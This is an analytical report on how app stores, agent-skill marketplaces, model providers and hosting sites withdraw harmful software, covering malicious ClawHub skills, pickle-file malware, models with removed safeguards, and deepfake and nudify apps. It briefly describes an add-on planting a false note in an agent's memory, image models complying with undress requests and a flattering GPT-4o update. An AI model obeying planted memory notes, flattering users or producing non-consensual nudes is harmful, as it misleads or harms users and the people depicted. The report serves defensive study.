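| Samsung's store | 53 days |
| Huawei's store | 30 days |
| Xiaomi's store | 30 days |
| Oppo's store | 28 days |
| Markets other than Google Play, overall | 34 days |
| On a device, after detection | about 24 days |

(For devices, the paper's abstract gives 24 days and its detailed results give 20.)

Apps that Norton's software had detected stayed on devices for weeks. Android sandboxes security apps like any other app, so they can warn the user but can't delete other apps. People acted quickly when the harm was obvious. They took about half an hour on average to remove one family of malware that displayed fake FBI warnings, and about four hours to remove another that locked the screen. A less noticeable family, which antivirus companies call "datacollector", lasted 15 days. Warnings are therefore a weak substitute for remote disabling, especially against software designed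 to go unnoticed.

Some harmful apps also moved between stores. Shen and colleagues found 3,553 that appeared in another store after their last observed install from the first. One app infected three of the study's phones through Oppo's store in August 2019 and two through Vivo's later that month. It then reached Google Play, where it infected 215 phones over nearly five months. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers tracked identical files and would have missed any app that its developer had altered slightly.

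Apps that moved to a new market usually lasted less time there than was typical for that market. On Google Play, for example, they lasted 58 days. The researchers suggest this is because antivirus companies could already recognize them. If so, stores could help one another with little effort by sharing the hashes of apps they remove, and marketplaces for skills could do the same.

### Why Google Play's figure is longer

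At 77 days, Google seems to have taken more than twice as long as its rivals. Shen and colleagues suggest that the gap could instead arise because Google Play attracts more attackers or because Google gives developers longer to remove an offending component. The method itself may also have produced much of it.

Suppose two stores each list a harmful app for exactly 90 days, and people install it at random times during that period. If researchers observe *n* installs, the expected time between the first and last is 90 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) days, which is 30 days for two installs and 77 days for 13. Two equally slow stores can therefore produce figures much like those in the study, simply because more people use one of them.

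In at least one family of fake apps, each active file from Google Play infected about 14 of the study's phones a month, compared with about four for files from elsewhere.

Different definitions of "harmful" may also explain a little of the gap. The researchers counted apps containing InMobi's advertising software as harmful, but InMobi was one of Google's preferred partners, so Google had no reason to remove those apps quickly. Files classed as malware lasted just as long on Google Play, at 79 days, so definitions can't be the main explanation.

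For every store, the study also tracks individual files rather than apps, and an update replaces one file with another. If a developer updates a harmful app, the old file's measured lifetime ends even though the app remains available. The researchers found 1,349 apps on Google Play whose versions belonged to different harmful families over time, and these lasted 250 days on average. The finding that each store removed at least 91% of its harmful files may also overstate removals. The researchers treated a file as removed when they stopped seeing new installs of it, which could also mean that the developer had updated the app or that people had lost interest.

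The study shows that harmful apps typically remained available for at least several weeks in every store. This is a minimum because an app may have been listed before the first observed install and after the last. Determining which store acted fastest would require the date when each one first had good reason to suspect an app, and none of them publishes this.

### What a delay costs

If an app gains 1,000 installs a day and stays in a store for 77 days, it reaches 77,000 devices. If the store removes it after 34 days, it reaches 34,000. Every week of delay adds 7,000. (The rate is invented, and real installs tend to come in bursts.)

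Removing the listing doesn't help the 77,000 people who already installed the app, but remote disabling might. If people keep the app for 24 days on average, about 53,000 of them will have deleted it by the time the store takes it down, and somewhat fewer than 24,000 phones will still have it.

How much good remote disabling does depends on the kind of harm. An app with abusive advertising does a little more damage each day, so disabling 24,000 copies prevents most of the damage still to come. A password stealer may take the password within a minute of installation, so disabling it weeks later does little for anyone. For that kind of app, the fourth step, telling all 77,000 people to change their passwords, matters more than the third, disabling the app.

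### ClawHub's response to the 2026 attacks

ClawHub removed most of the malicious skills from the first attacks within about a week, but its early response was disorganized. This timeline combines accounts from three security companies: OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, and, for the March and May entries, the work of Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks.

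| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 27 | Attackers publish the first of a small group of malicious skills |
| January 31 – February 2 | They publish hundreds more |
| February 2 | Snyk finds a fake ClawHub tool with 7,743 downloads |
| February 3 | ClawHub removes the fake tool, and its author relists it under a new name the same day |
| By February 3 | ClawHub has deleted the accounts behind 372 of the 386 skills on OpenSourceMalware's list |
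| February 4 | The relisted tool has nearly 100 installations |
| March | The security company JFrog discloses another malicious skill |
| Mid-May | That skill is still available to download |

A week is fast compared with the persistence figures for Android. But OpenSourceMalware had to contact ClawHub's administrators and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, several times by email and on social media before Steinberger replied. ClawHub also removed the listings from only one of its two outlets. After the accounts had gone, most of the skills remained in OpenClaw's official public code repository, where anyone could still download them.

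ClawHub then added scanning by VirusTotal, and now blocks downloads of skills judged malicious but leaves suspicious ones available with a warning. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily, in case a clean one turns malicious. The skill that JFrog disclosed got past the scanners because its author had added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters to a file, and many scanners skip files that large. A person could have blocked the skill by hand after reading JFrog's report, so it survived until May as much because nobody acted on the warning as because the scanners missed it.

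Marketplaces have responded well when researchers reported skills to them directly. After Unit 42 reported five malicious skills, OpenClaw deleted them all and banned their publishers. The two registries studied by Liu and colleagues dealt with all 157 skills reported to them, 147 of them before the researchers submitted their paper. Some "removed" skills, however, were only delisted, and their files may still be in their authors' own code repositories.

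None of this affects a skill that someone has already installed. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains how ClawHub can hide, quarantine or revoke a listing, but gives no procedure for disabling installed copies or warning the people who have them. Publishers can get an email when the scanner flags their skill as malicious. These emails help honest developers correct mistakes, but may also alert an attacker to a detection before the victims know about it.

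### What is left after removal

Even if ClawHub could delete every installed copy of a skill, some of the damage would remain. Some malicious skills that posed as automatic updaters also created a scheduled job on the user's computer. Unit 42 found that this job kept the attackers' connection open after the user removed the skill. Google faced a similar problem in 2011, when it had to send phones a repair tool as well as delete the apps.

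Copies can also return from backups. Shen and colleagues found that Samsung's phone-transfer tool had carried about 14,000 harmful files onto 35,500 new phones, where they stayed for 93 days on average. Skills are even easier to copy because they are ordinary folders. A company may have the same skill on a shared drive, in a code repository and on a dozen laptops, perhaps with small changes that give each copy a different hash.

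Stolen credentials keep working until someone changes them. OpenSourceMalware believes the malware from the February attacks looked for browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to reach servers and cloud services. A victim would have to replace all of these from a clean computer, or the malware could steal the new ones too.

A deleted add-on may also leave something behind in the agent's memory. Suppose the finance team's invoice add-on had the agent save a false note that a supplier had changed its bank account. After the team deletes the add-on, the agent could still pay the wrong account next month. The team can erase the agent's whole memory, which also loses the useful notes, or search for the bad one. Agent platforms could make that search much easier by recording which add-on was active when the agent saved each note.

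Some of the agent's actions cannot be undone. The supplier's competitor has already read the confidential attachment, and a cryptocurrency payment is generally irreversible. The team can still find out what the agent did and warn the people affected, but only if it has a record of those actions.

### Bouzoukas's proposed duties for marketplaces

Bouzoukas proposes six minimum duties for marketplaces that distribute agent add-ons. They should verify publishers' signatures, disclose what each add-on can access, restrict risky actions by default, give users a readable activity history, maintain a working kill switch, and remove abusive add-ons within a stated time while notifying the people affected. They should also publish the share of add-ons that have verified publishers and clear disclosures, and how long they typically take to disable and remove an add-on once it has been judged malicious.

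The list is sound, and it covers the steps that ClawHub's rules leave out. Its main weakness is that it gives marketplaces duties many can't perform alone. ClawHub can check a signature or set a deadline for removing a listing, but only the agent platform can restrict an add-on's actions, record them or stop them.

Marketplaces and platforms could divide the work:

1. The marketplace publishes a signed list of the versions it has withdrawn, identified by their hashes.
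2. The platform downloads the list regularly and checks each add-on against it before loading it.
3. If an add-on is on the list, the platform disables it and tells the user why, what the add-on had access to and which passwords to change.
4. The user can appeal or, for less serious problems, turn the add-on back on.

This design would also protect privacy, because the platform could check the list on the user's computer and the marketplace wouldn't need to know who had installed what. The activity history should stay with the user or their employer for the same reason. A full record of what a finance agent read and sent would be valuable to a thief, and a volunteer-run marketplace is a poor place to keep it. But the list wouldn't catch altered copies, and it would work only on platforms that chose to check it.

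The proposed response time would also be better measured from the first credible report than from the marketplace's decision that an add-on is malicious. Otherwise, a marketplace could ignore a report for two months, make its decision, remove the add-on an hour later and publish a response time of one hour. As proposed, the clock would not have started for the skill that JFrog disclosed in March while ClawHub's scanners were still passing it. It would also be better to publish separate times for removing the listing and for disabling installed copies. Marketplaces should report times for the slowest tenth of cases as well, because a typical time can hide a few very slow ones.

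Bouzoukas wants independent reviewers to check these figures against samples of the underlying records. These checks would be worth the effort because, without them, a marketplace has an obvious reason to decide for itself which reports were credible.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

A model provider can stop a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the provider's servers, far more completely than Google can stop an app. When the provider refuses requests, every product that uses the model loses it immediately. The provider doesn't have to wait for millions of phones to come online or persuade users to delete an app.

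Withdrawing a model also stops the harmless applications that depend on it. Suppose 10,000 applications depend on a model and 20 of them are scams. The provider could stop the scams by closing 20 accounts, whereas withdrawing the model would stop all 10,000 applications. Google doesn't have this problem when it disables a malicious flashlight app, because no other app depends on that one.

Withdrawing a model makes sense when the fault is in the model itself, for example if it follows hidden instructions much more readily than its developer realized. Even then, the provider may be able to return to an earlier version. OpenAI began doing this in April 2025, within days of releasing a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. A provider could also turn off one dangerous function, such as control of a web browser, and keep the rest of the model running.

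Suddenly withdrawing a model can itself do damage. If the finance team's agent loses access to its model after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, the next agent to handle the invoice may pay it again. Developers can prepare by making such steps safe to repeat and by choosing and testing a substitute model in advance.

Scammers would probably recover from a model's withdrawal sooner than careful developers would. Someone sending fake delivery messages can switch to another company's model in an afternoon and won't mind if some of the messages come out badly. A hospital that tests every new model before using it with patients' records may need weeks. A provider that can identify the harmful accounts should therefore close those first, and withdraw the model only if that wouldn't stop the harm.

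## Fine-tuned and downloadable models

A provider can withdraw a hosted model because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, never leave the provider's servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without asking the provider. The controls on a fine-tuned model therefore depend mainly on whether only the provider that trained it has the weights or other people have downloaded them.

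### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

Suppose that a tutoring company wants a model that marks essays the way its own teachers do. It uploads several hundred marked essays, the provider trains a private version of its model on them, and the company uses that version through the API. The provider can act at four points:

1. It can screen the training data. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud service, Azure does this automatically. If it finds material above a set severity in categories such as hate, self-harm or violence, the training job fails. The customer learns which categories caused the failure and pays nothing.
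2. It can test the result. Azure evaluates each tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.
3. It can monitor requests to the tuned model, as it does for any hosted model.
4. It can withdraw the tuned model or close the customer's account.

Training data that looks harmless can weaken a model's safeguards, so a provider has to test the model as well as screen the data.

These tests are also sometimes wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that a tuned model failed OpenAI's safety tests, although its training data consisted of questions about data analysis and the steps for answering them. An older dataset that had once passed also failed with the same settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again.

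Fewer developers may use OpenAI's fine-tuning service in future. OpenAI's *Model optimization* describes its fine-tuning guidance as moving into legacy documentation, and OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, which are now old. Developers who want to tune a newer model may turn to open-weight models, and then no provider has to screen, test or monitor anything.

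### Models as content and as tools

A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face can scan a model's files, make people log in or accept a licence, hide the model from search, or delete it, but none of this affects copies that people have already downloaded.

The site also has to decide which models to treat this way. Gorwa and Veale (2024) argue in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that this is unusually hard because a model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool.

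A model can memorize some of its training data. Researchers found that GPT-J, an open-weight language model, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. A model can also piece together something that appeared nowhere in the data, such as a person's biography or an imitation of their voice. A site that hosts the model may therefore be hosting illegal or private material that nobody can find by looking through the files.

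Gorwa and Veale describe three standards a site could use to judge a model as a tool: the use its maker intended, misuse that has actually happened, and what people could do with it. Intended use is the easiest to judge, since the maker usually describes it. But a model that swaps faces in videos might pass on intended use and fail the other two standards.

Their cases show sites improvising. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had trained it on a dataset of more than 130 million posts from a message board notorious for hate speech, then used it to post there over 30,000 times. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered this. Its chief executive first suggested disabling the online demonstration but keeping the model available, but the company eventually blocked all access. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, because the licence of one component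 banned political uses. A site that enforces every licence lets the people who write the licences set some of its restrictions.

GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, had faced similar problems with hacking tools. In 2021 it removed code that exploited flaws in an email product made by its owner, Microsoft. Security researchers objected, because they routinely publish such code after a flaw has been fixed. GitHub settled on a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware during an attack. It also removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, but other copies were still on the site four years later.

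GitHub now bans projects that are designed for making non-consensual intimate images or that encourage it. The rule still depends on intended use, so a general image editor with the same abilities is allowed. GitHub has also grown to more than 180 million developers, which makes it even less practical for staff to examine what each project could do.

Civitai, which specializes in image models, started in late 2022 with almost no moderation. By 2023 it had banned suggestive images of real people, and its staff reviewed images from models that uploaders had labelled as depicting a real person. Gorwa and Veale point out that someone making abusive images is unlikely to add a label that leads to review. Civitai also let users offer rewards, called bounties, for models of specific people.

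### Models made to imitate real people

Many uploaders did label their models, which let researchers count them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected all 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024. Together they had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

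Only 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". These figures are weak evidence of how people used the models, because Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid such words. They also don't show that the models without these tags were for sexual images.

A fairly small group of accounts uploaded most of the models. The models came from 2,804 accounts, of which 1,397 had uploaded just one. The other half supplied 96% of the models, an average of 23 per account, and a single account supplied 975. Banning prolific uploaders would have removed most of the supply, at least until they opened new accounts.

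In a second sample, Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular image-model families. Models of real people made up 18% of those on Civitai and 4% of those on Hugging Face. The gap may partly reflect the sampling, since the researchers included only small add-on files from Civitai but all kinds of variant from Hugging Face. The sites' rules also differed, with Hugging Face prohibiting depicting people without their consent and Civitai permitting such models if the displayed sample images were not suggestive.

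The bounties are evidence of demand. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) analyzed 14 months of public requests and found that most were for tools to steer a model rather than for finished pictures. More than half the requests were for sexually explicit content, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*.

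### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai changed its policy on real people when the companies that process its card payments objected. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, in spring 2025 the site banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people earning money from real people's likenesses and made models of real people harder to find. Civitai lost its processor anyway and paused card payments from May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, it banned models of real people altogether, citing the processors and new laws in the US and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). It also began accepting cryptocurrency, according to Decrypt's *Civitai Turns to Crypto After Credit Card Processor Ban*.

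The ban didn't remove copies that people had already saved. Users organized to archive the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 re-uploaded to Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made most of them harder to find. Others may have moved to sites where nobody has counted them. One likely destination, Tensor.Art, soon restricted similar models under the same pressure (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

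Payment companies can act against a whole industry at once, because most commercial sites need to accept cards. But they don't examine individual models, and they have no obvious reason to care whether a lawful model disappears along with the abusive ones. They also have much less influence over a site that doesn't depend on card payments for its income. When Transformer asked about the re-uploaded models for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face said it was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and encouraged people to report any they knew of.

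### Hugging Face in 2026

Hugging Face had about 300,000 models when Gorwa and Veale studied it in 2023. It now has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). In the same announcement, Huang says NVIDIA has agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion and promises that the site will stay open to every model builder.

Besides files to download, the site has 1.5 million "Spaces", web pages where people can try a model without installing it. The model behind a Space often runs on Hugging Face's own machines, which gives the company far more control than it has over a download. For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) had a language model check the source code of the nearly 500 most-liked Spaces that produce images or video for safeguards. Only 3% checked their output for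 explicit images, and none checked what users submitted, though the code review would have missed any safeguard built into the model itself. The researchers then gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a woman and a simple request to undress her, and seven complied.

To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin published image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualize the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. They consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because theirs weren't advertised for sexual use. But the error message could have pushed the figure up if people with sexual requests were more likely to reword them and try again. The share of users who made sexual requests might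 also be lower than 73%. Even so, sexual requests were clearly common.

The findings prompted France's high commissioner for children to refer the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). In the US, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face about its review process in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). The letter refers to the company's reported position that it isn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform.

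That may be true of every Space, since they run all sorts of code and many have nothing to do with images, but it is a weak reason for doing nothing about popular image editors. Most of the few Spaces that check their output use a ready-made function that comes with Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. Hugging Face could require a similar check before it lends its machines to a Space that edits photographs of people. Such a check would also block some consensual images, but users could still make those on their own computers.

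Hugging Face's ban on models designed to break into systems or write malicious code is just as hard to apply. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the company was hosting more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Such a model answers requests that the original would refuse, which is useful to criminals but also to security testers and people tired of needless refusals.

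In October Hugging Face took down one of these, a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3, and so did other people's models advertised for attacks. Hugging Face didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only that one. If the name was the reason, uploaders can comply by renaming a model without changing what it does.

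### Malicious code in model files

A model file can also contain malicious code that harms the person who downloads it. This problem is separate from deepfakes and much easier to scan for.

A downloaded model can run an attacker's code if it was saved in an old format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and the computer follows them when it opens the file. An attacker can add an instruction to run any command, such as one that gives them control of the computer. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the model's numbers and their labels, so opening the file runs no code from it.

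Measurements vary with the definition, as they did for skills. Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face's files, reported in April 2025 that it had found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories, or about 3.7%. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao et al., 2024) reports 91 malicious models among 705,000 monitored, or 0.013%. Files that do something risky for an innocent reason probably account for most of the gap.

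Attackers can evade these scanners. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that their makers had compressed in an unusual way and deliberately damaged. The scanner couldn't read the files properly, but a computer trying to open them would run the attacker's code before reaching the damage. Refusing pickle files would be safer than scanning them, though it would break many older models.

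None of this helps the person in a deepfake, because a model that generates someone's face, saved as safetensors, contains no malicious code and will pass every scan for it.

### Why testing every model is harder than scanning apps

Testers would have to run a model to find out what it can produce, and the result depends on what they ask for. As with agents, people can ask for anything, so a tester who asks only for landscapes will not learn whether the model makes fake nudes.

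Deciding what to test models for, and what counts as failing, is much harder than paying for the tests. Hugging Face has gained about 2,400 models a day since August 2023. If each took an hour to test on one graphics chip, the site would need 100 chips running all the time, which a company worth $12.93 billion could afford. The hour is an invented figure, and the largest models need many chips at once.

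Small add-on files make this worse. Of the celebrity models on Civitai, 80% used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and stores a correction to it. A model consists largely of big tables of numbers. For a table *W*, LoRA learns two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and the computer uses *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. A table with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million numbers, but its correction can be stored in 131,000, less than 1% as many. This makes the correction quick to train. Hawkins and colleagues found guides claiming that 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a powerful home graphics card were enough to train one.

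Users can also combine several corrections, and use a correction with other models of the same design. One file might reproduce a woman's face and another might make a model better at drawing nudity. A tester who tried each file separately could reasonably pass both, even though together they could produce nude images of her. 1,000 compatible files make 499,500 possible pairs, and a new base model can change the result for all of them.

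For models of real people, a site could avoid much of this testing by asking whether the person agreed to the model, since any accurate model of someone's face can help make a fake nude of them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require evidence of consent before hosting such a model. This wouldn't catch an uploader who presents a real person as an invented character, but it would put the burden of proof on the uploader instead of the victim.

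### Tracing where a model came from

If someone discovers a dangerous flaw in a base model, the site needs to find every model made from that base model. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the base model in their model's description, and the site uses this to display a family tree. But they can also leave the field blank or fill it in wrongly. The two counts of Qwen's descendants mentioned earlier differ by a factor of about two, which suggests that even the size of a family can be quite uncertain.

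There are three ways to check a model's descent without trusting the uploader:

- Comparing hashes identifies exact copies but not altered ones. Civitai could have sent Hugging Face the hashes of the models it banned.
- Comparing weights can reveal a fine-tuned relative, because brief training usually changes the numbers only slightly. It requires access to both models.
- Comparing answers works even when the weights are secret. A tester gives two models the same prompts and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, found 80–90% of derived models this way, and 90–95% of their positive results were correct.

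These error rates are low enough for choosing which models to examine, but not for deleting thousands automatically. Knowing a model's ancestry also isn't enough to know its faults, since further training may have removed an inherited fault or added new ones.

### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties such as documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

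If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the usual threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations. A good home graphics card does very roughly 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 15 minutes of LoRA training takes about 10¹⁷. Reaching the threshold would take as much computing as over 300,000 such runs.

The rule spares hobbyists and small companies a lot of paperwork, and a company that retrains an entire model should arguably document what it did. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's safeguards or teaching it someone's face takes very little of it. People who do either therefore have none of these duties, though other laws may still apply to them, including those against making or sharing intimate images.

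Hosting sites are also not covered by the EU's strictest platform rules, which apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face reports 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably still below the threshold, although the law can also count visitors without accounts.

### Sideloaded apps and downloaded models

Downloading a model and sideloading an app both give people software without a gatekeeper's approval, but a sideloaded app still has to run on a phone whose operating system Apple or Google controls.

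| | Sideloaded Android app | Fine-tuned model on a provider's servers | Downloaded model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check before use | Play Protect scans the app | The provider can test the model | The hosting site may scan the files for malware |
| Limits while running | Android's sandbox and permissions | The provider can block requests and replies | Only those the user sets up |
| Monitoring | Play Protect scans the phone periodically | The provider can inspect requests | None required |
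| Stopping existing copies | Google can disable the app | The provider can withdraw access | No one can do it remotely |

A careful user can run a downloaded model in a sandbox, and should if the model controls an agent. The sandbox protects the user's own files, but it doesn't protect a woman whose photograph is used to make a deepfake. An image model needs only the photograph, a prompt and a graphics chip, and it can work offline. Android's sandbox would allow all of that too. Phones are better protected mainly because Google can recognize and disable harmful apps, and no company can do the same to models on people's own computers.

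Gatekeepers can still act before a model is downloaded. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) estimates that tens of developers release the open models capable of making sexual deepfake videos, and that tens of sites distribute them. Thousands of people modify the models, hundreds of applications use them, and millions of people use the results. A few models produce a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos, including versions of Wan that people get largely from a few sites, such as Civitai.

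Regulating the developers and sites would be far more practical than regulating the millions of users. Developers can also remove sexual images from the training data before they release a model, which makes misuse harder, though someone can still add the ability back. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that people who want a fake nude typically use a service that runs a model for them instead of installing one, and the company behind that service can refuse such requests.

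## Harmful apps that make money: the case of nudify apps

Many services that make fake nudes are ordinary phone apps. Apple and Google both ban these apps but also earn money from them, taking up to 30% of payments made inside them. So they are a useful test case for whether a store enforces its own rules, and outsiders tested this several times in 2026.

### A harm the phone can't detect

DreamFace, an app that turns photographs into short videos, had more than 10 million downloads by January 2026. In one test for *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the Tech Transparency Project gave the app a picture of a woman in a sweater and jeans standing in a café. The tester asked for a video of her taking her top off and dancing, and DreamFace produced it.

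Malware scanning, sandboxing and permissions would not have prevented this harm, because the app needs no malicious code and needs access only to the photo its user picked. The person harmed is not the user and may never find out which app made the video.

The same model can also animate a holiday photo or show someone in a new coat. Whether a video is abusive depends on the photograph, the request and whether the woman shown agreed. The app package that Apple or Google inspects contains none of this information. The company that runs the model sees the photograph and the request, but a store can find out that an app makes abusive videos only by using it as an abuser would.

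### The January count

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched Google Play and the App Store for words like "nudify" and "undress" and added apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. It then tested the apps with AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist, using only free features. It found 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could undress a woman in a picture. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. According to the analytics firm AppMagic, people had downloaded them 705 million times and spent $117 million in them.

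These totals overstate how much people used the apps for nudity, because they include everyone who downloaded DreamFace to make a talking avatar. The group also counted apps that would show a woman in a bikini but not naked. It counted some paid apps based on the templates on their home screens.

Apple and Google declined to comment to the group but asked for its list of apps. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned other developers. Google said it had suspended several, and hours later it had removed 31. Each store removed more than half of its apps on the group's list after someone else had found them.

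### Calls to remove Grok and X

Apple and Google were already under pressure over a much larger company. In early January, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children. Three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to remove X and the separate Grok app.

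Neither store removed either app. X limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing people into revealing clothes. When the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app that spring, the app rejected requests to undress women in uploaded photos. Regulators probably deserve more credit for these changes than the stores, since the British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations in January.

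### Search suggestions and advertisements

The Tech Transparency Project's next investigation, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published on April 15, examined how people find these apps. Testers searched each store for seven terms from new accounts and tried the first ten results for each term. Apple's store returned 46 different apps, 18 of which could undress women or show them scantily clad. Google's store returned 49, 20 of which could do the same.

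Apple had sold the top position in three of the searches to apps of this kind. The results for "deepfake", for example, began with an ad for a face-swapping app that, when tested, put a clothed woman's face on a topless body. Google displayed a row of sponsored apps, including one with a template called "AI remove clothes". The stores also suggested search terms as people typed. Typing "AI NS" in the App Store brought up "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several more nudify apps.

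Apple declined to comment and removed 15 apps. Google removed seven and said it investigates violations when people report them. But a company that sells an ad on searches for "deepfake" should know what its customers might be looking for without waiting for a report.

### San Francisco's demand

On July 16, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 face-swapping apps, eight in the App Store and five in Google Play. TechSpot reported that Chiu argued the companies were helping to sell illegal deepfakes, since they listed the apps, handled the payments and kept a share. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply. He also wanted them to stop processing payments for the developers and to do regular reviews to keep replacement apps from appearing.

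Google said it had removed all five and had suspended hundreds of other apps with nudification features. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, Apple removed three of its eight, began closing their developers' accounts and warned four more developers. Apple didn't account for the eighth in its statement.

In August, *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads* (Mendes, 2026) reported on another app for making pornographic deepfakes of real people. One of the app's ads featured a woman who resembled a prominent American politician.

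### Apple's new rule and the October count

Apple revised its guidelines on October 16. Guideline 1.2, which covers user-generated content, now explicitly includes intimate images made without consent, whether or not AI made them. Apps must actively prevent and remove such images or risk removal themselves, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. Rijo adds that the threat applies to developers who fail to fix a violation after Apple notifies them. (The companion rule, 2.5.19, deals with apps that change after review.)

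The new wording weakens the common excuse that an app was not meant for nudity. The developer of the face-swapping app Swapify, for example, said it was "not designed, marketed, or intended" for nudity after testers used it to put a woman's face on a video of someone undressing. The revised guideline requires developers to prevent such images whatever their apps were designed for.

Apple announced the change three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on a third investigation. Apple had probably been drafting the rules already, but the request may have affected the timing. The group's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), published on October 19, found 135 nudify apps that test accounts for a 13-year-old could download, even with parental controls on.

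| | January | April | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the group found apps | Searches, plus CNBC's list | First 10 results for 7 terms | First 15 results for 14 terms |
| Nudify apps | 64 | 18 at Apple, 20 at Google | 135 |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Apps' revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

The October search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which presumably brought in some very popular general-purpose apps. The average app found in October had earned about $29 million, compared with $1.8 million in January. The problem therefore did not grow thirtyfold between April and October. The larger figures measure how many people had an app that could make fake nudes, whether or not they used it for that.

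Both stores had started blocking searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". But they still showed ads for nudify apps to the teenage accounts, and apps they removed from the stores kept working on the test phones.

The operators of the disguised apps that WIRED exposed in November had been publishing them for about a year, sometimes dozens a week. Apple removed 19 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

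### Why the stores acted slowly

The Tech Transparency Project suspects that money made the companies less vigilant. They have a conflict of interest, since they earn commissions on subscriptions and also sell the ads. But the commissions on the January apps were small. At the maximum rate of 30%, the two stores would have earned a combined $35 million over the apps' lifetimes. Gurman estimates that Apple alone makes over $20 billion a year from the App Store, so risking lawsuits for the commissions on these apps would make little business sense.

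*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) gives the $3.9 billion from October as the stores' revenue, but that is what the apps took in. The stores' share would be at most $1.17 billion, most of it probably from ordinary photo editing. This sum could still influence whether a store removes a popular photo editor or asks its developer to fix it. The companies haven't disclosed what they earn from the ads.

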